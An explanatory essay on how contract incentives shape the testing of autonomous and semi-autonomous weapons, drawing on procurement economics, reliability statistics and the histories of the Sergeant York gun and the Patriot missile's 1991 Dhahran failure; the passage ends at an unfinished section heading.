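# Defense contractor incentives and the testing of autonomous weapons

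## How weapons are bought and tested, and what each party gains

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. In the United States, private companies build most of these weapons for the Department of Defense (the Pentagon). Toh and Ayoub (*The Business of Military AI*, 2026) put the department's fiscal year 2026 request for "autonomy and autonomous systems" at $13.4 billion, including remotely piloted drones.

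The companies that sell these weapons and the military services that want them each do part of the testing. A company earns money by winning contracts, passing milestones and delivering on time, and a test that exposes a fault can hold up all three. But money doesn't explain every bad test. Weapons also fail because the engineering is hard or the crews lack training, and a service at war may have good reason to field a weapon that is only partly tested. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the government paid the supplier for, who held the test data, who could stop the weapon from being fielded, and what people did with bad results.

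### From requirement to fielding

A hypothetical small drone flies ahead of ground troops, finds enemy radar vehicles and dives into them without an operator approving the target.

The Army starts by writing a requirement, which covers how far the drone must fly, what share of radars it must find and how often it may attack the wrong thing. A program office, the team of officers and civil servants who manage the purchase, turns this into a specification, a budget and a schedule, and hires a contractor. Test officials would ideally join at this stage, because they know which requirements nobody can test, but they often have no right to. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programs for Congress, found that the Pentagon's policy on developmental testing gave testers a part in the acquisition strategy on two of its faster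 tracks but had no similar language for major programs. The separate policy on operational testing did give testers a part in the strategy for major programs.

Developmental testing comes next, while the design can still change. It is meant to find and fix faults, and much of it is verification, which checks whether the drone meets its specification. The contractor runs some of these tests, the government others. The program office may have its own test officials, but in some cases they only review data the contractor provides.

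The factory then builds a small first batch, and the Army takes drones from it for operational testing. Ordinary soldiers fly the drone in realistic conditions, against people playing the enemy, to find out whether it works in use. This is closer to validation, the check that a system does what its users need. A test organization inside the service, here the Army Test and Evaluation Command, runs the trial. For major programs, the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983, must approve the test plan and afterwards reports to the defense secretary and Congress. The government also runs live-fire tests to measure how well the weapon destroys its targets and, where it matters, how well it survives being hit.

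After the director reports the test results, a senior acquisition official weighs them against cost, schedule and military need and decides whether to approve full production. Our drone would also need senior review under the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, and a review of whether forces can use it lawfully.

By the time soldiers first fly the drone in a realistic trial, the government has paid for a batch and the production line is running. Starting production before testing is complete, a practice called concurrency, saves time if the weapon works. If it doesn't, the government owns drones that need rebuilding, and everyone who approved the early start has a reason to hope the fault is minor.

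Program officials often blame their delays on problems discovered late in testing. GAO's auditors disagree. They compare testing to the canary in the coal mine, because programs win approval on optimistic assumptions, including about how they will do in tests, and testing shows where those assumptions were wrong. In June 2025 the auditors found that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, compared with 10 years for 82 programs in 2019. If the auditors are right about why programs run late, cutting tests would hide some of the delay but do little to address its cause.

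### What the contract pays for

Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the firm's costs and adds a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, it pays an agreed sum, and the firm keeps any savings and absorbs any overruns. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's 1986 model is the standard economic treatment of the choice between the two. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the model in *Jean Tirole* (2014), which explains Tirole's Nobel prize.

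The firm's production cost is C = β − e. Here β is how expensive the job is for this particular firm, and e is the effort its managers put into saving money. The government observes C but neither β nor e, so when it sees a high bill it can't tell a hard job from a lazy firm. Suppose the firm announces an expected cost Cᵃ in advance and the government pays

t = a + b(C − Cᵃ),

where a is a lump sum and b is the share of any overrun that the government covers. The managers will keep economizing until one more dollar saved costs them 1 − b dollars' worth of effort. With b = 1, the cost-plus case, they make no effort at all. With b = 0, the fixed price, they make the full effort. But a fixed price high enough to attract a firm with a hard job hands a large unearned profit to a firm with an easy one, and the government can't tell which it is facing. Laffont and Tirole showed that the best scheme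 is a menu, from which the most efficient firm picks a fixed price and every other firm picks some sharing of overruns.

Quality complicates the case for fixed prices, because a fixed price gives the firm a reason to save money on anything the buyer can't check. This matters for what economists call experience goods, whose quality the buyer discovers only after purchase. Laffont and Tirole found that a buyer who cares a lot about the quality of such goods should move toward cost-plus contracts and accept the waste. Reliability in combat is close to a pure experience good. The Army can count drones on delivery, but it can't see then how they will react to a decoy that the enemy hasn't built yet. A realistic test before purchase lets the buyer see at least some of the quality in time to act on it. The case for fixed prices therefore depends on how good the testing is.

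Efficient firms with easy jobs should prefer fixed prices, so in any comparison of real programs, the firms under each type of contract differ from the start. A good record under fixed prices may only reflect which firms agreed to them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences makes this point about studies of regulated companies, and it applies equally to weapons.

Many contracts mix the two forms. Under an award-fee contract, the government withholds part of the firm's fee, and officials decide at intervals how much of it the firm has earned. The Navy's development contract for the F/A-18E/F fighter combined award fees with cost sharing and performance incentives. Award fees let the government reward things that no formula captures, such as candor about faults. They can also encourage the wrong priorities, since a firm will focus mainly on schedule if that is the main thing officials grade.

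An other transaction agreement is a flexible contract, often for a prototype, that is exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. It suits companies that have never sold to the military and don't want to build an accounting department to start. Under certain conditions, the government can award a production contract after a successful prototype without a new competition, so a good demonstration may be worth far more to the firm than the payment for the prototype. The standard clauses on rights to technical data don't apply automatically, so officials have to negotiate for the data they will want later. Toh and Ayoub doubt that the Pentagon always has what it needs to check proprietary AI systems and monitor how they perform.

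The middle tier of acquisition is a fast track on which a program can use any of these contracts. Programs on it should finish prototyping or fielding within about five years, with fewer reviews than a major program faces. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) counts 23 large programs on this track, worth at least $49 billion. The track works best with existing technology, yet 18 of the 40 programs that entered between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, and some ended without a usable weapon. The services gain an early start and less paperwork. Staff at the operational test office, whose work the track reduces, told GAO in 2026 that they feared the services could also use it to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. Their concern does not show how many tests, if any, have been avoided.

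### What each party gains

The contractor's largest reward usually comes from production, years after the development contract. *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2013) explains why, drawing on a 1989 paper by the economist William Rogerson. A firm competes once, for development, and if it succeeds, it receives a series of fixed-price contracts for successive lots. It cuts its costs during one lot, but the government negotiates the price of the next before seeing those savings, so the firm keeps them for a while. It therefore earns more than the same capital would earn elsewhere at similar risk.

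Rogerson regarded these profits as prizes for innovation. In *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy* (1992), he argued that this was their most important function and that the rules for setting profit on defense contracts did not account for it. The prize gives the firm a strong reason to deliver what the government has defined as success. Dominy and colleagues add that this incentive is only as strong as the government's ability to take away the remaining profit by canceling the program, cutting the quantity or bringing in a second supplier. The government has much less to take away when one contract covers both development and a handful of units, as with satellites.

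The prospect of winning later production lots affects a contractor differently depending on how hard it expects the operational tests to be. If it expects hard tests, and expects to lose later lots if it does badly, it should look for faults early and at its own expense. It can win the same lots more easily if it expects soft tests. The threat of losing later lots also shrinks with every lot the government has paid for.

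Incentives inside the government are no simpler. *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process* (Rogerson, 1994) discusses them alongside the conflict between government and firms. The manager of a program office is responsible for cost and schedule, and will probably have moved to another post before the weapon is used much. The same office also controls money that testers need. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers rely on programs to fund digital tools, and that programs with little money to spare may not invest in them.

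A military service wants the weapon, and a poor test report can endanger its budget. But its own people will use the weapon in combat, so it has a stronger reason than any other party to want accurate results. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, argues that how widely forces use AI systems will depend on trust, and warns that severely cutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage adoption. On that view, sellers whose products work also benefit from credible tests.

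Members of Congress gain votes from bases and factories in their districts. Reilly (2024) argues that officials gain larger budgets from contracts and have little incentive to catch overcharging. But Congress also has an interest in independent testing, because it can't examine a weapon itself and an independent test report is one of the few ways it can find out what it is paying for.

The operational test office sells nothing and gets no credit for fielding a weapon, which makes it a useful source of bad news about the weapon. But it takes some of the blame for a fault it missed and almost none for a weapon that arrived two years late. Its staff therefore have a reason to ask for one more trial, so industry complaints about excessive testing aren't necessarily self-serving.

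### An invented example: the optional test

Suppose the contractor for our drone can run a test that the contract doesn't require. The numbers are invented. The test costs $2m and has a 20% chance of finding a fault. If it finds one, the firm loses $10m in delay and repair. If the firm skips the test and the drone has a fault, that fault later causes $100m of losses in failed missions, refits or deaths.

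On average, testing costs the firm $2m + 0.2 × $10m = $4m, and skipping the test causes a later loss of 0.2 × $100m = $20m. Society therefore gains $16m from the test. The firm gains only if it bears more than 20% of the later loss, because its share, s, must satisfy 20s > 4. If it bears 10%, it skips a test worth five times its cost, even if everyone in the company is honest. Hiriart and Thomas (2015), in *The Optimal Regulation of a Risky Monopoly*, study a more general form of this conflict, in which a regulated monopoly can save money by spending less on preventing harm to others.

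Write c for the price of the test, q for the chance that it finds a fault, R for the cost of finding one and L for the later loss. The condition becomes

s > c/(qL) + R/L.

With the numbers above, each term on the right equals 10%. If the government pays for the test, the first term disappears but the second remains, because it comes from what the firm loses by learning the result. A firm that bears 5% of the later loss would therefore turn down even a free test.

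Contract terms move the threshold. Add an on-time bonus of $15m that the firm forfeits if it finds a fault, and testing costs it 2 + 0.2 × 25 = $7m on average, which raises the threshold to 35%. Or suppose that $6m of the original $10m is repair work, and that a cost-plus contract repays both the repair and the test. The firm then risks only the $4m of delay, and the threshold drops to 4%. (The same contract would probably repay the firm for later refits too, so s would fall as well.)

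Rogerson's prize, the profit from production, fits into the same calculation. The firm will test if it expects a missed fault to cost it more than $20m. Say it expects $60m of profit and sees a 50% chance that the government would cancel if a fault were exposed. The expected loss is $30m, so the firm tests. Concurrency weakens this incentive because the firm earns some of the profit before the fault comes to light. If it has already earned half, the expected loss is $15m, and it doesn't test.

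The example assumes that the firm knows the odds, that the repair works and that only money matters. But engineers also have professional pride, and executives have some fear of prosecution. The example also leaves out urgency. If the delay leaves troops without a drone they need, society bears part of the burden of testing and the $16m shrinks.

### Why autonomy is hard to test

Only a few factors affect how an artillery shell performs, and their effects change smoothly, so a tester who has fired at 10 and 20 kilometers can infer something about 15. The drone has to recognize a radar vehicle in any terrain and weather, at any angle, under camouflage, and next to a school bus. Ten such factors with four settings each give 4¹⁰ combinations, a little over a million. Testers can choose a subset that covers, for example, every pair of settings, but it may miss failures that occur only when three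 or more settings combine.

A human operator can use judgment to handle situations that a weapon's designers did not foresee. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) points out that removing the operator moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. It also lists common problems, including requirements that are too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable. "Avoid civilian vehicles" is a sensible order to a soldier, but as a drone's specification it leaves the tester to decide what counts as a civilian vehicle, how certain its identification must be and how many mistakes are too many.

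Learned software makes this worse. A neural network learns to tell a radar truck from a bus by training on examples, not by following a rule that a programmer wrote. Good results on similar examples may reveal little about how it will handle strange ones. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, warns that repeated training runs on the same data can produce different models. It also tells evaluators to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit the hardware on board. Compression may make the software in the drone behave differently from the software in the laboratory.

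Under the manual, developers train the model on one set of data, tune it on another and share a third set with the testers. The testers also keep an independent set, with unfamiliar and erroneous inputs, that the developers never see. A firm that could see this data could fit its model to it, intentionally or not. Even a perfect score on the hidden data would leave doubts, since CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, observes that technical measures of a module may not reflect how the whole system performs in operations. The manual also expressly excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

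Opponents will also study the drone's mistakes, and once they find a pattern of paint or a jamming signal that fools the drone, they will use it every time. A failure that occurred once in a thousand random trials can become the normal case within weeks. When the contractor responds with a software update, the drone no longer runs the software that was tested. The Department of Defense therefore wants operational testing to keep pace with changes to the model and to continue after fielding.

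Autonomous weapons are in some ways easier to test than crewed ones. No pilot dies when a drone crashes, and CNAS argues that test safety rules should reflect this so that testers can work more efficiently. Testers can also run far more live trials with a cheap drone than with a fighter. The number of trials needed can be calculated fairly exactly.

### How many clean trials are enough

Let p be the probability that the drone fails in any one trial. If trials are independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Now suppose the Army wants to rule out a failure rate of p or worse with 95% confidence. It needs enough trials that a drone this bad would produce a clean record at most 5% of the time:

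(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 1% this gives 299 trials, all without a failure. For p = 0.1% it gives 2,995. In general, n is approximately 3/p. At an invented price of $100,000 per trial, the first claim would cost about $30m to support and the second about $300m. A demonstration with ten successes rules out only failure rates above about 26%.

The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that the drone is good, which would depend on what the Army knew about it beforehand.

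The rule also makes it hard for decent weapons to pass. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% standard, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. After one failure, the Army could still support the same claim, but it would need 473 trials in total with no second failure. A contractor may therefore have an honest objection to a zero-failure test, though one with a poor product can raise the same objection.

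The arithmetic holds only under conditions that tests of autonomous weapons tend not to meet. Trials must be independent. If the Army flies 30 runs in each of ten settings, and the setting alone determines the result, it has effectively run ten trials, not 300. The trials must also resemble the war. If one encounter in twenty will involve a type of decoy that never appeared on the range, 3,000 clean runs give no information about that encounter. Someone must also notice and count every failure, which gives power to whoever may declare a run invalid because of a sensor fault or bad weather. A firm that counts only its best streak can reach 299 clean runs with a drone that is less reliable than the streak suggests.

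Engineers can learn more by combining trial counts with other methods. The Department of Defense recommends simulation, adversarial testing and runtime assurance, in which a simpler monitor intervenes when the autonomous software goes outside safe limits. Simulated trials cost almost nothing, but their results are only as reliable as the simulator's match to the real world, which is uncertain, and the contractor often built the simulator.

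Finally, the weapon must stay the same throughout the trials. Strictly, a software update after trial 299 sets the count back to zero. Engineers will argue that most of the old record still applies, but while they may well be right for a small change, judging whether they are takes detailed knowledge of the code, and the people who have it usually work for the firm that wrote the update.

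## The Sergeant York gun and the founding of the Pentagon's test office

In the early 1980s the US Army ordered 146 anti-aircraft guns from Ford Aerospace, a subsidiary of the Ford Motor Company, before testing one in realistic combat conditions. The gun was mounted on an old tank chassis. Its radar and computer were meant to find aircraft, rank them by threat and aim at them with little help from the crew. The Army called the program DIVAD, for division air defense, and named the gun the Sergeant York after a hero of the First World War. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the program in August 1985, when Ford had delivered 64 guns.

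The Army had reason to hurry. The Arab-Israeli war of 1973 had shown that armored columns needed protection from low-flying jets, and that the Soviet Union had a mobile gun with four radar-directed cannons to provide it. The Army's own 20 mm Vulcan could neither drive off attack helicopters nor keep up with the new M1 tank. Major Michael Ditton, an Army lawyer, recounts this history in a case study (Department of the Army, 1988). He notes that guns had shot down 91% of the fast American jets lost over North Vietnam, so it was reasonable to prefer a gun to a missile.

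### How the gun aimed itself

A search radar swept the sky, and the computer sorted and ranked what the radar detected. A tracking radar adapted from the F-16 fighter then followed the target while a laser measured its distance. The computer predicted where the target would be when the shells arrived, pointed the twin 40 mm guns there, and corrected the aim by tracking the shells in flight. The guns fired about 600 rounds a minute, compared with up to 3,000 for the Vulcan. To compensate, the designers used shells that burst a few feet from the target. Because a crew of three decided whether to shoot, the York would probably count today as a semi-autonomous weapon.

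Shells took about seven seconds to reach the gun's maximum effective range of four kilometers, and the contract allowed eight seconds between a target's appearance and the first shot. It is hard to predict where a plane will be after such a long flight. A pilot who turns at twice the force of gravity for seven seconds ends up about ½ × 20 × 7² = 490 meters from where a straight course would have taken him. Ditton thought a human gunner was better at predicting this, because he could see the plane's wing flaps move and guess which way it would go.

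Hovering helicopters caused a different problem. A Doppler radar distinguishes aircraft from the ground by their motion. An object approaching at speed v shifts the frequency of the echo by 2v/λ, where λ is the radar's wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 centimeters, typical for a fighter's radar, a jet closing at 100 meters a second shifts the echo by about 6,700 hertz. Trees and hills barely shift it, so the radar can discard unshifted echoes as clutter, but this also removes most of the echo from a hovering helicopter. What remains comes mainly from the spinning rotor.

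The F-16's radar had been proven in the air against other aircraft, but officials who knew the test results told Stars and Stripes (1985) that the York's software was never able to distinguish low-flying targets, especially hovering helicopters, from the clutter around them. By several estimates, the automatic controls accounted for as much as $2m of each gun's $6.5m price.

### A purchase at arm's length

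The Army started the program in February 1977 and wanted guns in service by October 1983. To meet that schedule, it gave Ford and General Dynamics fixed-price contracts in January 1978 to build competing prototypes within 29 months, using proven parts, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), an audit published after the cancellation. Both firms had to meet 12 firm requirements but could give up any of 43 others to cut costs, which allowed Ford to leave out night vision.

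Army officials visited each firm for two days a quarter and otherwise relied on the firms' own reports, because the Army wanted to protect commercial secrets and avoid a legal protest from the loser. General John Guthrie, who picked the two finalists, told Stars and Stripes that he had instructed the program manager to "keep all those cotton-pickin' people out." Charles Bernard, who ran land warfare programs at the Pentagon, recalled that when he asked the manager in 1978 how things were going, the manager had no idea. The Pentagon's inspector general later testified that the strategy left the government with "minimal test information" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Prediction problems in the acquisition process*, 2019). He also found that Ford had obtained subcontracts for $84m less than the prices it showed the government, a figure the Army disputed.

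The Army compared the prototypes in a shoot-off between June and November 1980, although neither was ready. By most accounts General Dynamics hit more targets, 19 to 9, but Ford won. The journalist Gregg Easterbrook, on whom Ditton relies here, reported that an Army laboratory scored the bursts of Ford's proximity shells as certain kills and disqualified General Dynamics' proximity shells for using a non-regulation fuze. The scoring may have been sound, since such shells can destroy an aircraft without touching it, but it took place after the firing had ended and decided the contest. GAO thought the Army should have developed both guns further before choosing, as it had advised in January 1980, but did not question the Army's preference for Ford's design.

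On May 7, 1981, Ford received a contract, capped at $1.725 billion, to finish development, with three yearly options for 50, 96 and 130 guns (the Army later cut the last to 117). The Army exercised the first two at target prices of $350.1 million and $438.5 million, or roughly $7.0 million and $4.6 million a gun. It planned to buy 614 guns in all for $4.04 billion.

Each option had a fixed deadline, regardless of test results. Ford had offered the prices while competing with General Dynamics, and if the Army let an option lapse, it would have to renegotiate with Ford as its only supplier. The fixed prices were meant to put risk on Ford, but they also gave the Army a reason not to wait for test results. GAO concluded that officials gave too much weight to keeping these prices.

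The warranty required Ford to correct, at no extra charge, any failure to meet the contract's specification in a controlled developmental test, but it did not cover failures in operational testing. Ford therefore had good reason to find parts that missed their specifications, and much less reason to look for ways a gun that met every specification might still fail to protect a column of tanks.

### What the tests found

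Between November 1981 and January 1982, the Army checked the gun and found that Ford had not fixed all the faults from the shoot-off. GAO's *Tests and Evaluations Still in Progress* (1982) warned in February that nobody could yet reliably assess the gun. A seven-month reliability test was next, but the prototype failed three times to qualify for it. On a 50-mile road trip its fire control radar worked only intermittently, and in a cold chamber its computer behaved erratically below 25°F. The Army's test agencies gave up on the test, and Ford and the project manager ran a smaller version themselves. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) called this a departure from normal practice.

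The Pentagon approved production in May 1982 anyway. It argued that Ford knew how to fix the faults, that the Army needed the gun urgently and that delay would cost money. According to Ditton, the inspector general later found that the operational data required for the decision did not yet exist, and that officials had presented developmental results in a way that made them look operational. Someone had alleged on the Pentagon's hotline that the Army exaggerated the gun's lethality by 300%. The inspector general agreed that the figures for kills and engagement times were too high, but described them as optimistic rather than fraudulent. The complete data arrived in November, six months after the option fell due, which is the clearest evidence in the case that the Pentagon put a contract deadline ahead of testing.

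Congress also received little information. Henry Connor, a GAO official, told a Senate committee that the Army had planned a durability test of 15,000 rounds and 4,000 miles. The gun fired about 3,600 rounds and broke down so often that it covered less than 300 miles (Connor, 1984). The data sheet for Congress stated only that there had been fewer events than planned.

The first production gun arrived in March 1984, five months late, and a senior Pentagon official told the Army to hold off on the third option until it had solid results. In Ford's own tests that year, the gun met 18 of 26 specifications, missing those for reaction time and the chance of hitting a non-maneuvering aircraft, among others. Figures given to the Senate put the reaction time at 10 to 11 seconds against hovering helicopters and 11 to 19 against planes. A five-day trial that summer was too short and artificial to support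 firm conclusions. The three guns in the trial hit moving targets but had trouble keeping up with the older M60 tank.

Weinberger then ordered a $54m series of tests for 1985. In the developmental part, the gun met 141 of 163 specifications. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 it missed particularly significant. The subsystem that powered and moved the gun ran for 36 hours between failures, but the contract required 260.

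The operational part ran from April to June and produced 51 valid trials of half an hour each. Aircraft attacked a friendly force, which either Yorks or Vulcans defended. The Army had decided beforehand that the York would pass if it cut losses to air attack by 27 to 36% compared with the Vulcan. Four groups of evaluators then judged the results:

| Evaluator | Method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Army experimentation center | Gave most weight to over 1,200 chances to engage an aircraft | Ineffective |
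| Army operational test agency | Used the trials, leaving out those where the aircraft posed no threat | Met the Army's standard, but too often out of service |
| Army secretary's office | Used the trials | Significantly better than the Vulcan, with faults to correct |
| Pentagon's operational test office | Reviewed the same data as the Army | Better than the Vulcan, but ineffective and unsuitable for combat |

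Both ways of counting had flaws. The 1,200 chances came from a few dozen trials, so they were far from 1,200 independent pieces of evidence. Leaving out trials reduced an already small sample and let evaluators decide, after the trials were over, which ones to count. The Pentagon told GAO that the experimentation center's report was only a quick first look and that the Army's later evaluation used better data.

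Much of the disagreement, though, arose because the Army judged the York by whether it beat the Vulcan, which it did, while the operational test office judged it by whether it protected the force, which suffered heavy losses. The Army accepted that the gun was ineffective against helicopters hovering at long range. Its own test agency also found that the gun was ready for action at most 64% of the time, against a requirement of 90%, and perhaps 33% once waits for parts and paperwork were included.

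Weinberger canceled the program on August 27, 1985. The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985) reports that he said the gun offered only "marginal improvements" and that stopping would save $3 billion. Congress would provide more money only if he certified that the gun met its specifications, and it had just failed 22 of those specifications. The test results gave him a good reason to cancel, but he also had political reasons. A congressional aide told Time that Weinberger needed to kill the gun to keep any credibility in Congress, where members wanted cuts to reduce the deficit.

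### Stories about the gun

The best-known story about the York is that its radar locked on to a latrine's exhaust fan. This is physically possible, because fan blades shift a radar echo much as a rotor does, but accounts of the incident differ. *Shooting Down a Loser*, a Los Angeles Times editorial on the gun's cancellation, attributed the story to congressional investigators and placed the incident in a recent test. Ditton, citing a magazine, dated it to November 1982 and said the first guns had already left the production line, but Ford delivered no production gun until March 1984. *The Sergeant York gun* (Adam, 1987) gives the fan story as an example of a published report that may not be true, along with a report that the turret swung toward a stand full of officers at a demonstration in February 1982.

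According to Defense Media Network, Representative Denny Smith of Oregon made a more serious charge, that the Army had faked tests, some of them with drones that carried radar reflectors. The Army does seem to have used reflectors. By Ditton's account, the radar could not detect a stand-in helicopter fixed at one height, and technicians added reflectors, four in all, until it could. Whether that was cheating depends on whether the drone then gave a stronger echo than a real helicopter would. Reporters also inferred from Army film that crews on the ground had blown up undamaged drones, but an eyewitness told Ditton that the York's shells had knocked the drones out of control before the safety officer destroyed them.

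### The case for the gun

James Ambrose, the under secretary of the Army, argued that the Pentagon had tested the York against a threat it was never built for. The Army had ordered a gun with a range of four kilometers. Reports from Afghanistan then described Soviet helicopters that could fire missiles from six, and the Pentagon made that the standard. Ambrose considered the threat largely theoretical, because pilots would seldom hit anything from that distance in the cloudy, rolling country of central Europe. In the 1985 trials, the pilots playing Russians could hover six kilometers away, and they destroyed the force below. That is a fair objection to the helicopter results, but it does nothing for the breakdowns or the slow reactions inside four kilometers. (Ambrose had himself been a vice president of Ford Aerospace until 1981.)

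The Army also thought canceling the gun was bad business. Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986) reported the Army's estimate that another $200m would have paid for a fleet of 263 guns. The article put the expected cost of termination at about the same amount. Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Ford Sign Settlement on Sgt. York Program* (1989) put the final cost to taxpayers at $1.445 billion. Ford said little in public, but a spokeswoman said in the article that the company had backed the program fully and felt strongly about meeting its commitments. Sources close to Ford told the paper the company had expected to lose more than $200m on the gun, though another source called that greatly exaggerated. A retired general who had supported the York complained that Ford had not lobbied very hard for it.

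If Ford was losing money on each gun, its profit would have had to come from later orders, and the pressure to stay on schedule may have come more from the Army than from Ford. But the Army and Ford had close ties. Ditton repeats a press report that at least six Army officers, four of them lieutenant generals, retired and took jobs at Ford Aerospace during the program, and that Ford hired the former director of the Fort Bliss tests soon after winning the contract. This does not prove that anyone did Ford a favor, but an officer who hoped for such a job would have had a reason to go easy on the company.

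The difficulty of the engineering also explains much of the York's problems. The Army bought its Multiple Launch Rocket System in much the same way, with two competitors and early production, and fielded it in just over six years. But a rocket launcher carries no radar and doesn't have to find or follow a moving target. The Army had also scheduled an operational test of production launchers before full production, and the York's original plan had no such test. GAO could not determine how much of the York's delay came from the technology and how much from the acquisition strategy. Lewis, a former leader of the DIVAD team, told Stars and Stripes that he would now choose a simpler gun, but doubted that anyone would pay for a weapon that promised to do only 70% of the job.

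### The test office and its powers

Congress created the operational test office in the *Department of Defense Authorization Act, 1984* (1983), which became law on September 24, 1983. By then reformers in Congress were complaining that the services graded the weapons they wanted to buy, and the York had been getting bad press for about a year. It is uncertain how much the gun contributed to the office's creation, since its most damaging tests came after the law. Another weakness of the old system, according to Connor, was that several Army groups tested each weapon and reported separately, and nobody was responsible for working out what the results meant together.

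The office's independence comes from who appoints the director and who receives the reports. Under the U.S. Code section *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints the director from civilian life, and a president who removes one must tell both houses of Congress why. The director approves test plans and, before full production, must tell the defense secretary and Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The director cannot veto production, so the secretary can go ahead after a bad report, but Congress will have received the report too.

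The York was an early trial of the arrangement, and Weinberger accepted the test office's verdict over the Army's. But the reporting duty applies only to full production. The Army had ordered 146 Yorks, nearly a quarter of the planned total, as initial production, and the law would probably have let it do the same again. GAO recommended that accelerated programs test for major shortcomings before the first production order. The Pentagon replied that its existing rules were enough, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented because the program it concerned was over. In 2025, the Pentagon sharply cut the test office's staff.

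In 1986 Congress also required live-fire testing, after a dispute over the Bradley, an armored troop carrier. James Burton, an Air Force colonel at the Pentagon, wanted to fire real anti-tank weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition to see what would happen to the soldiers inside. The Army preferred to start with more limited tests. The law, parts of which the National Academies reprinted, covered both major systems and munitions. It too let the Army build the first batch before the tests were done.

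## Patriot missiles in 1991 and 2003

The Army treated Patriot, its other new air defense weapon of the early 1980s, more cautiously than the Sergeant York. By 1983, faults in early tests had kept Patriot in low-rate production for three years. That year, in *Results of Production Testing Should Be Considered Before Increasing Patriot's Production*, GAO advised the Army to see how the first production units performed before raising the rate. Raytheon was the main contractor, and the first units entered service in 1984.

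The Patriot missile system failed in opposite ways in two wars. In 1991, a battery didn't fire at an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

### How Patriot classifies a target

A Patriot battery has one radar, a control station and usually eight launchers. The radar sends out pulses and records each echo as a position. The computer joins these positions into a track, which gives the object's speed, height and direction. It then compares the track with stored criteria for aircraft, cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radars). It also checks whether the object answers an electronic challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that replies automatically. The system treats a missing reply as a sign of an enemy,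 although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also fails to reply.

Patriot is a semi-autonomous weapon in semi-automatic mode, because the battery fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon supervised by its crew.

The Army psychologist John Hawley worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls asking one of the contractor's engineers about the origin of the automatic mode's logic, which came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was designed to defend against a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit and a mistake would hardly have mattered. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and the Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode. But a ballistic missile arrives too fast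 for a person to approve each step, so crews switched to automatic mode when Iraq began firing Scuds in January 1991.

### The clock at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base had been running for over 100 hours and never engaged the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

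After detecting a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next and processed only the echoes from a small region around that point, called the range gate. An object that turned up inside the gate was confirmed as a Scud. The prediction depended on the object's speed and on the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But one tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals:

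0.1 = 0.000110011001100…

The computer's registers held only 24 bits, and it dropped the rest. GAO's figures for the resulting drift match a fraction cut off after 23 binary places, which would leave one bit for the sign. Multiplying 0.1 by 2²³ gives 838,860.8. The computer kept 838,860 and lost the 0.8, so every tick of the clock came out short by

0.8 / 2²³ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds.

A hundred hours contain 3.6 million ticks, and 3.6 million such errors add up to 0.3433 seconds. A Scud flying at about 2,000 meters a second covers 687 meters in that time. (An error common to two clock readings would cancel when the computer subtracted one from the other, so the software was presumably mixing times with different errors.)

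The gate shifted by 55 meters after eight hours and by 137 meters after 20, when the target was at the edge of the gate and the system could no longer track it. After 100 hours, the gate of the battery at Dhahran had shifted five times as far as it would have after 20.

Rebooting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The Army had the information it needed to order this by February 11, when its Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to time, so it would reach the critical 50% after 20 hours, but officials didn't do this calculation. They assumed that nobody else ran the system for so long. They released a software correction on February 16, and on February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran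 on February 26, one day after the attack. Officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

The warning came from Israel because Israeli commanders had connected data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had recorders available but refused to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

Running a Patriot for a day and checking the position of its range gate would have exposed the simple software error. But the designers expected the system to move around Europe and run for only a few hours at each site. The Army ran an endurance test after the war. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) blames the distance between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. That explanation fits the evidence better than greed does. Nobody earned anything by leaving the clock error uncorrected, and the project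 office produced a correction five days after it got the Israeli data.

### How many Scuds Patriot hit

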